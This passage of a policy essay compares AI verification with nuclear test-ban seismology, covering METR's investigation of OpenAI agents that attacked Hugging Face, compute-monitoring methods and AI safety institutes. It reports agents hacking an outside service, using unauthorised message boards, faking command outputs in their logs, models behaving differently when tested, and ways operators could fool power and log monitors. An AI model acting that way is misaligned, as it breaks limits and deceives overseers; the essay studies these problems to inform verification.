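Nobody could have discovered this through a public interface. Investigators needed the logs, and even those were not fully reliable, because agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the agent that wrote it. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

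Repeated visits let the investigators correct mistakes. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later a much broader set. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

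METR's investigators had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not rerun the events with one condition changed, which is the normal way to find a cause. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent. They warned that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

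OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations and one that OpenAI added. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's report covered the full course of events. OpenAI's report disclosed early signals that could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

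OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the cuts hid nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody could call such a report independent "in any sense". Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data.

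METR's answers are credible because it explained its methods, listed its own errors and published findings that embarrassed its host. But their scope was narrow. A government that wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough could not find out from METR, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave that question out.

### Open-weight models as research material

Academics don't need permission to study models whose weights anyone can download. Such models give researchers the third layer of access in full. They also make results easier to repeat, because a company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have saved.

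Hardware is still a problem. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so such a model just fits on eight of them, but not on the typical academic's four GPUs. Retraining it takes several times as much memory. Most developers who publish weights also keep their training data and code private, so researchers can examine what a model learned but not how it learned it. The non-profit Ai2 does publish the data and code for its OLMo models, but they are much smaller than the leading ones.

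Early in 2026, Stanford HAI judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. By the end of the year, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind. That delay matters little for much of science. If researchers find the same weakness in open models from several developers, closed models probably have it too. Similarly, a method for detecting lies that works on one large model is worth trying on others.

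The delay matters much more for decisions about a particular new model. Officials have to decide about a closed model before academics can study an open one of similar ability. Even then, the two may behave differently because their developers trained them differently. Some dangerous models never reach the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the attack as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release.

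### Does lost access mean lost authority?

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, even when they are formally free to speak. If so, academics' opinions of unreleased models should carry little weight with ministers.

The test-ban debate suggests a more limited conclusion, that outsiders can keep their authority without inside access if the evidence they can reach answers the question a government is asking. Governments wanted to know whether a rival had set off an underground explosion and how large it was. University seismologists could gather evidence on both questions without seeing inside a weapons laboratory, because such an explosion sends waves through the ground that anyone with the right instruments can record.

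Outsiders can still see one sign of AI development, because large amounts of compute need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI bases its estimates of compute capacity on companies' power figures, financial filings and analysis of data centres. In November 2026 it estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

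But these estimates are much vaguer than they first appear. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The clearest series comes from OpenAI, and only because it is the one leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test without the tester's cooperation. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and outsiders can't tell from the size of a data center how its owner divides the compute between uses. Above all, the amount of compute is a poor guide to what a model will do, whereas a treaty could limit nuclear explosions by yield because yield was closely tied to the damage a weapon could cause.

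Outsiders also learn about AI systems when those systems harm someone outside the company that built them. Hugging Face reported when it had cut the attackers off, and the transcripts METR read matched its account. Outsiders learned of the 1954 fallout in the same way. But they learn this way only after the harm is done, and only if it extends beyond the company. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026, but the public didn't find out until August, when OpenAI disclosed it.

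Academics can still speak with authority about how released products behave, whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and roughly how fast companies are adding compute. They have lost most of their authority on whether a particular new model is safe to release, the question on which a government most needs advice from people who do not work for the developer.

Unequal access also makes it harder for researchers to settle their disagreements. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found a divide between frontier companies and universities over AI that could automate AI research. A company researcher said that leaders raised the risks themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics described a sceptical culture, shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises. Company staff can dismiss the sceptics for not having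 seen the latest models, and the sceptics can reply that company staff have a financial interest because they own shares. Teller and Bethe could not dismiss each other so easily, because both had worked on the bomb.

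## Does AI have a verification science comparable to test-ban seismology?

Nuclear scientists who distrusted each other could rely on instruments as well as experience. Both sides could estimate the size of a rival's underground explosion from its seismic waves, with a known margin of error. AI has no method as good yet. In the laboratory, researchers can now tell from a chip's power supply whether it is training a model. But nobody can reliably estimate from such a signal how much hidden work was done, let alone how dangerous the resulting model is.

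### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists express the strength of an explosion's waves as a magnitude, on a scale where one extra unit means waves ten times as large. To estimate yields, they plot the magnitudes of explosions with known yields and draw a line through the points. They can then read a new explosion's yield off the line, as the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes.

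For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the line as

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, and a 150-kiloton explosion, the limit under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, has a magnitude of about 6.08. An error of 0.1 in the measured magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.36, so a 150-kiloton test could look like 110 kilotons or 204. Because both sides could calculate this error, diplomats could argue about whether a treaty should tolerate it.

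The line depends on the rock at the test site. For Nevada, the constants are 3.92 and 0.81, and a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of only 5.68. An American analyst who used the Nevada line for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have estimated about 470 kilotons and reported a large violation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and many seismologists replied that officials had not allowed enough for the difference in geology.

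Better data reduced the disagreement. American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986, and in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Seismologists are still refining how they estimate yield from magnitude. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, fitted a new line relating the two for explosions that the Soviet Union set off for civilian purposes.

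### The Geneva experts and their 5-kiloton threshold

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958, long before seismologists had most of this data. The Western and Soviet-bloc delegates agreed on a design for a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. The network would use seismometers, air samples and other instruments, and the experts thought it could identify most explosions of about 5 kilotons or more. They expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like underground explosions of about that size, and inspectors would have to visit those sites to tell whether an explosion had occurred.

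There was little evidence behind this threshold. According to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, the first relation between magnitude and yield was based on a series of chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test. The negotiators wanted the relation mainly to estimate how many earthquakes a year would be as strong as a bomb of a given size, since each was a possible false alarm.

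In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States fired more underground tests in Nevada. The seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so a bomb of a given size would look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are more common. When American delegates presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators suspected that the United States was backing out of what the scientists had agreed.

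Albert Latter's theory of muffled explosions then widened the dispute. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity weakens the seismic signal because the hot gas pushes on the walls too gently to crush the rock. An ordinary 5-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of almost 5. Khalturin and colleagues estimated that a fully muffled one would have a magnitude between 3 and 3.5, with seismic waves roughly 30 to 100 times smaller.

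Each side also found it hard to believe the other's measurements. In 1960 Soviet delegates reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced as strong a seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. The Soviets gave no details, so Latter refused to accept the claim. It makes sense now that seismologists know how much more strongly rock in Central Asia transmits seismic waves than rock in Nevada does.

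More data could also remove a worry. In the early 1990s, seismologists feared that blasts in mines and quarries would hide small nuclear tests, because the yield formula predicted several blasts an hour in the range where a muffled bomb would appear. The actual number of detectable blasts was about a hundred times smaller, because miners usually set off many small charges in quick succession, which produces much weaker waves than setting off the same amount of explosive all at once.

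Seismology gave the negotiators of 1958 much less certainty than its later reputation suggests. They had a physical signal and a shared method, but agreeing on the size of the errors took another thirty years of explosions. AI verification is at an earlier stage because researchers are still looking for the right signal to measure.

### What would an AI treaty limit?

Most proposals limit the amount of compute a developer may use to train a model. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to explosive yield, since it has a unit and requires physical equipment. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules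 rely on figures that the developers report themselves.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At roughly a kilowatt each, the chips would draw about 29 megawatts.

Experts disagree on the right limit for training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them would forbid training above a set limit, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

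Whatever the number, inspectors would have to determine whether the chips they know about are doing only what their owner declares and whether there are others they do not know about. The table lists the main technical methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and location checks | Who owns a chip and roughly where it is | Older untracked chips, and what any chip is doing | Low | Needs engineering but no breakthrough |
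| Satellite images and data-centre inspections | Large sites and the chips in them | Small or disguised sites, and activity between visits | Low for satellites, high for visits | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a chip is training a model | How much extra work a cheater has hidden | Moderate: sensors beside the chips | Tests on single chips |
| Network monitoring | Undeclared data entering or leaving a site | Hidden work whose results stay inside | High: a device on every outside link | A design, with no demonstration device |
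| On-chip mechanisms | Operations, code and model weights | Chips without them, and successful tampering | High: controls inside the owner's hardware | Research stage |
| Partial re-running of logged training | Whether the declared data and settings produced the model | Training on chips that keep no logs | High: access to data and weights | Some parts demonstrated |
| Checks on inference (running a finished model) | Whether recorded answers came from the declared model | Models running elsewhere | Moderate to high: access to users' requests | Some parts demonstrated |

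Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add three methods that depend on people: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and spying. These need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picked loyal staff for a secret project. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine all these methods so that if one failed, another could still work. They warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress.

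### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry could track each chip from the factory to a data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced, enough for more than thirty runs like the one above.

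To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The check would help to catch smugglers, but it would not show what a chip is doing.

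Satellites can find hidden data centres if they are big enough. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

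The 29,000-chip site would therefore be visible if its owner did nothing to hide it. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners tried to hide their sites, inspectors could not rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Reading the power supply

AI research has come closest to test-ban seismology by measuring the electricity that chips draw. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did other work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

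Training produces a recognisable pattern of dips in a chip's power draw. The dips occur when the chip updates the model's weights after each batch of data, because this step depends more on memory speed than on calculation. This step doesn't occur when a finished model answers questions.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught each of three disguises at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen that disguise before. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with small updates to only a few of the model's weights. The detector caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule for detecting the dip. All four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

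In a second test on an H200, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, which avoided having to guess how forbidden training would be disguised. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of samples containing forbidden training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

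One false alarm is too little data to establish a rate. If the rate it suggests held for every chip, inspectors at the 29,000-chip site would face about 3,300 false alarms an hour, whereas the Geneva experts worried about 20 to 100 doubtful earthquakes a year. Inspectors could ignore most of the false alarms by responding only when many chips trigger alarms together, since a large run uses thousands of chips at once. Nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster.

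The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. A test run of ordinary training would not have revealed the problem, because the detector still caught ordinary training.

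### How much computing can a power meter rule out?

These experiments show what kind of work a chip is doing. A limit of 10²⁶ operations also requires inspectors to measure how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, looked for the equivalent of the yield formula. Their starting point is simple:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

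To work out the number of operations from an electricity meter, an inspector would need to know the overhead and the energy per operation. But the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, because calculations with 8-bit numbers take far less energy than calculations with more precise 32-bit ones. The same calculation also takes less energy when most of the numbers are zeros.

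Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that keeps the chip busy 42 per cent of the time. Inspectors confirm the format, but they cannot tell from the meter whether this work used a little energy or a lot. The operator keeps its energy use low and uses the energy saved to run hidden 8-bit calculations during the other 58 per cent of the time. The A100 does 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden work can reach 2 × 58 = 116 per cent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

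That figure is a worst case, and a real operator might not manage every part of the trick at once. Kimpson and colleagues hid 41 per cent with a schedule that actually ran on the chip. The limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent in the best case for inspectors, where they could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and use several other checks.

Even 5.9 per cent of a large company's capacity is a lot of chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, it would be about 100,000, enough for three forbidden runs at once.

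Confusing the geology of Nevada and Kazakhstan changed a nuclear test's estimated yield by a factor of about three, but neither government could alter its geology, so scientists could measure the difference once and correct for it. A government could cheat by muffling a bomb to weaken the seismic signal, but that meant secretly digging an enormous hole. An AI operator can use software to change the energy used per computing operation from one second to the next.

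Researchers also lack measurements from real data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the method from one chip to a whole site, but has to rely on simulated power records. Companies have good reasons to withhold real records. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to reconstruct a model's design and even its weights, so a sensor that detects cheating could also help a rival steal the model. Test-ban monitoring carried less of this risk, because a seismometer in Norway revealed much less about how a Soviet bomb worked.

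### Checking logs and network traffic

Inspectors could also ask a developer to prove what it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three steps:

1. Software built into each chip saves a copy of the model's weights at random moments and records a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the copy.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
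3. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and re-run short stretches of the training, to check that the record really leads to the saved weights. Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training.

Random sampling gives this system something like seismology's known error rate. A training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year with every chip at full speed, would occupy about 4,000 H100s. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, about one in 25 would hold incriminating evidence, so a random sample of 60 would include at least one such chip nine times out of ten. Smaller runs are much harder to find. To catch one the size of the run that trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, inspectors would have to examine 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year.

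Verification would not need an enormous staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, and Shavit estimated that 232 could find training runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. But he assumed that there were 10 million chips and that all of them were known, and there are already twice as many. His system also needs logging software that owners cannot disable, and an exemption for chips doing other work, such as climate modelling, because he knew of no straightforward way for the software to distinguish that work from training.

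Rounding creates another problem for re-running. Different chips add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, so a cheater could blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding rules of several generations of Nvidia chips by testing them. They could then reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI, exactly on an ordinary processor. This removes one excuse for a mismatch when checking either a model's training or its answers to users.

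Inspectors need a reliable record of those answers to check them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would send inspectors a hash of all the traffic, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick records at random for a secure facility to check, and would not see the contents themselves. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the operator.

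The device uses optical splitters so that each side can watch the other's equipment without having to trust a chip the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to smuggle the results of secret work out over the network, but it would not stop the work itself, such as training a forbidden model and using it only inside the data centre.

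Mechanisms inside AI chips could in principle measure computation directly. H100s already count their own operations, but these counters are meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner can interfere with them. Ansari describes a stronger design in which a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. He cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

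### Why a compute limit wears out

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1974 and came into force in 1990, and its 150-kiloton limit still worked as intended because a bomb of that size did as much damage as before. A fixed limit on compute would allow more capable AI systems over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After two years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a quarter as many. About 7,200 chips could do that in 100 days, too few for satellites to spot reliably. After four years, 1,800 chips could do it over the same period. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to watch many more organisations, most of them harmless.

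A cheater willing to wait about 320 days could complete the original run of 10²⁶ operations on 9,000 chips without better algorithms. Those chips too could sit in a building that satellites might overlook.

A cheater could also try to hide a training run by splitting it among several sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, so developers put them in one place. Newer methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so this does not prove that a cheater could train one this way. If the methods scale up, the 29,000 chips could be divided among 29 sites of 1,000, each with cooling no more conspicuous than a supermarket's.

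Developers can also stay nominally below a limit. Ansari lists four ways to do this that other researchers have identified: improving an existing model with a small amount of extra training, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. Inspectors who counted only the operations in the main training run would miss all four.

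Some researchers therefore want agreements that cover algorithmic research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that scientists are not doing forbidden research of this kind. Testing new ideas still takes compute, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors would at least know where to start. But they would have to monitor individual scientists and their work, which test-ban inspectors never had to do, and the task would become harder once AI does much of the research.

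A treaty that froze frontier development would also become more fragile with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why with an economic model of such a pause. The world's computing capacity keeps growing while the permitted frontier stands still, so each year a country that cheats can reach the frontier faster, and the others have less time to respond. Verification would have to keep getting faster just to give the same protection.

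### Why a test score is not a yield

Instead of limiting the compute used to train a model, a treaty could forbid any model that scores above a certain level on tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators already test whether models can help make weapons or break into computers, but the scores are much harder to interpret than seismic magnitudes.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives this example and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to read a model's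 intentions from its internal calculations, but these methods don't yet give evidence that the whole field would accept.

Part of the difficulty is calibration. Seismologists calibrated their measurements against explosions of known yield. To do the same for AI, researchers would need many models for which they knew both the test score and the harm the model could do. They have plenty of scores, but they can hardly release a series of dangerous models to measure the harm. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could prove that a model had scored below an agreed level, someone would still have to show that the level kept people safe.

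A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators asked in the wrong way. Even if the model lacks the ability, someone may later add it with a little extra training or better tools. A score therefore shows the least a model can do under certain conditions, while inspectors enforcing a treaty on dangerous abilities would need to know the most it could do under any conditions.

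Tests of AI models also face evaluation awareness, the problem Christiano raised of models behaving differently when they detect a test. It resembles Latter's muffled explosion, since in both cases a weak signal may come from something powerful. But Latter could calculate how much a cavity would weaken the seismic waves, so negotiators knew roughly how large a hidden explosion might be. Nobody can yet calculate how much of a model's ability or intentions a test might miss.

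## Could AI safety institutes do what national weapons laboratories did?

A government needs people who work for years on what a test of an AI model might have missed. The people who did similar work on nuclear weapons worked at the weapons laboratories. Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and advise the government on the risks of AI. The institutes are much smaller than Los Alamos or Livermore, and they don't build the technology they test.

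### What the laboratories did for arms control

Negotiators brought weapons scientists to the talks because few other people knew how bombs worked. Ernest Lawrence, who had founded Livermore with Edward Teller, was one of the American experts at the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva. Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist and later defence secretary, advised the American experts. Thirty years later, C. Paul Robinson, who had run the weapons programme at Los Alamos, led the American side in the talks on verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

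The laboratories also built detection equipment. Los Alamos and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, made the sensors used on the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and later in the atmosphere. The first two satellites were launched in October 1963, days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force.

The weapons laboratories' most political job was to certify what the government could give up. A president who gives up testing has to know that the existing bombs will still work, and depends on their designers to tell him. When Bill Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, he tied it to a programme of simulations and laboratory experiments that came to cost about $4.5 billion a year. He also asked for a yearly judgement on whether the weapons were safe and reliable, and said he would be prepared to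 leave the treaty if nobody could vouch for an essential weapon. In October 1999 the laboratory directors told the Senate that they could vouch for the weapons at that point but could not promise that the new methods would always be enough. The Senate rejected the treaty days later, largely along party lines.

Some laboratory directors lobbied openly against limits on testing. In 1978 Jimmy Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore met him and argued that the stockpile needed testing, and Agnew later boasted that they had changed Carter's mind. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor, wrote to Carter with Richard Garwin and another Los Alamos veteran that the weapons could last without tests. Of these advisers, Agnew and Batzel were the ones Carter would have to ask each year whether the bombs still worked.

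### Two explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment grew out of the dispute over whether Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit. The Reagan administration wanted a way to measure yields without seismology, and Los Alamos had one, called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers a cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, while a device at the surface sends electrical pulses down it and times the echoes. The timing shows how fast the cable is getting shorter, which indicates the yield because a bigger explosion crushes the cable faster.

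Officials put the error of this method at about 30 per cent and that of seismology at a factor of two. Many seismologists thought that, with calibration, their method could be about as accurate without anyone drilling beside a rival's bomb. A cable that close to a bomb was also a problem for the weapons designers, because it might pick up signals that revealed the bomb's design. The two sides had to agree on equipment to block those signals.

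On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Both explosions were between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each host also measured its own explosion, and the two governments exchanged seismic records, so seismologists could compare their yield estimates for both explosions with those from another method.

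The governments then wrote the method into a new protocol to the 1974 treaty, for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. But the Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, before the treaty came into force that December, so American inspectors never used CORRTEX on a Soviet weapon under the treaty. The experiment did more lasting good by bringing the weapons designers together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992.

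### From laboratory to laboratory

In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the two Russian weapons laboratories, visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Their American counterparts returned the visit within the month. The laboratories began with joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, a subject that both sides could contribute to and discuss fairly freely.

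The more urgent problem was hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which Russia guarded mainly with fences, soldiers and closed cities. The governments' programme to improve security moved slowly because they could not agree on access to sensitive sites. From 1994 the American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes, which installed radiation detectors at gates and improved their tracking of the material. The work spread to dozens of sites. Russia ended most of it in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the United States.

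The scientists could move faster than the diplomats because each side already knew how to make a bomb and had the same reason to fear a theft. Both governments also let scientists who knew their most sensitive secrets talk to a recent enemy, and the American government paid for the work.

### The American, British and European bodies

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre then took its current name, which is the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST, the National Institute of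 Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Money and staff | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Part of the Commission's budget; more than 125 staff in 2025 |
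| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access, order changes and impose fines |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No routine access, but developers must notify it of their largest models |

CAISI, the American institute, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Los Alamos spends roughly $5 billion a year, about 500 times as much. Most of Los Alamos's spending pays for making and maintaining weapons, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but $10 million would not cover many specialists at the salaries AI companies pay.

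CAISI has also struggled to keep a director, whereas Norris Bradbury ran Los Alamos for 25 years. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST now does both jobs.

The EU AI Office does a different job, since it enforces a law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, ask for the source code, and order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The Office's staff also write guidance and promote European AI, so the number who test models is smaller than the total headcount.

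These bodies meet in an international network that began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is not a member.

### How much of the laboratories' work can they do?

The British institute comes closest to the weapons laboratories in its knowledge of the technology. Developers let it test models with some safety filters switched off, including Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited users. In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National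 Security Testing*). But any of these companies can stop providing access, whereas the weapons laboratories needed no agreement to examine their own bombs.

The institutes build instruments of a kind. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework that many other evaluators use to run tests. A NIST news list from late 2026 includes draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps a person do something they otherwise could not, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. These tools measure a model that somebody has handed over. They would not find a model that a rival was hiding, as the Vela sensors could find hidden nuclear explosions.

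An institute can also publish guidance while withholding its test results. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed. Its website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June. American officials can evidently still publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model more easily than those of an American one.

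Assessments of Chinese models also come closest to the laboratories' certification work. A president considering whether to slow American AI development would want to know how long the country's lead would last, and CAISI's duties include assessing "the state of international AI competition". In April 2026 it compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others on nine public benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. Such comparisons help to show how far behind a rival is, but not what the country would lose by stopping at a given point. That question is harder than the one laboratory directors faced when they vouched for existing bombs, because nobody knows what the models the country gave up would have been able to do.

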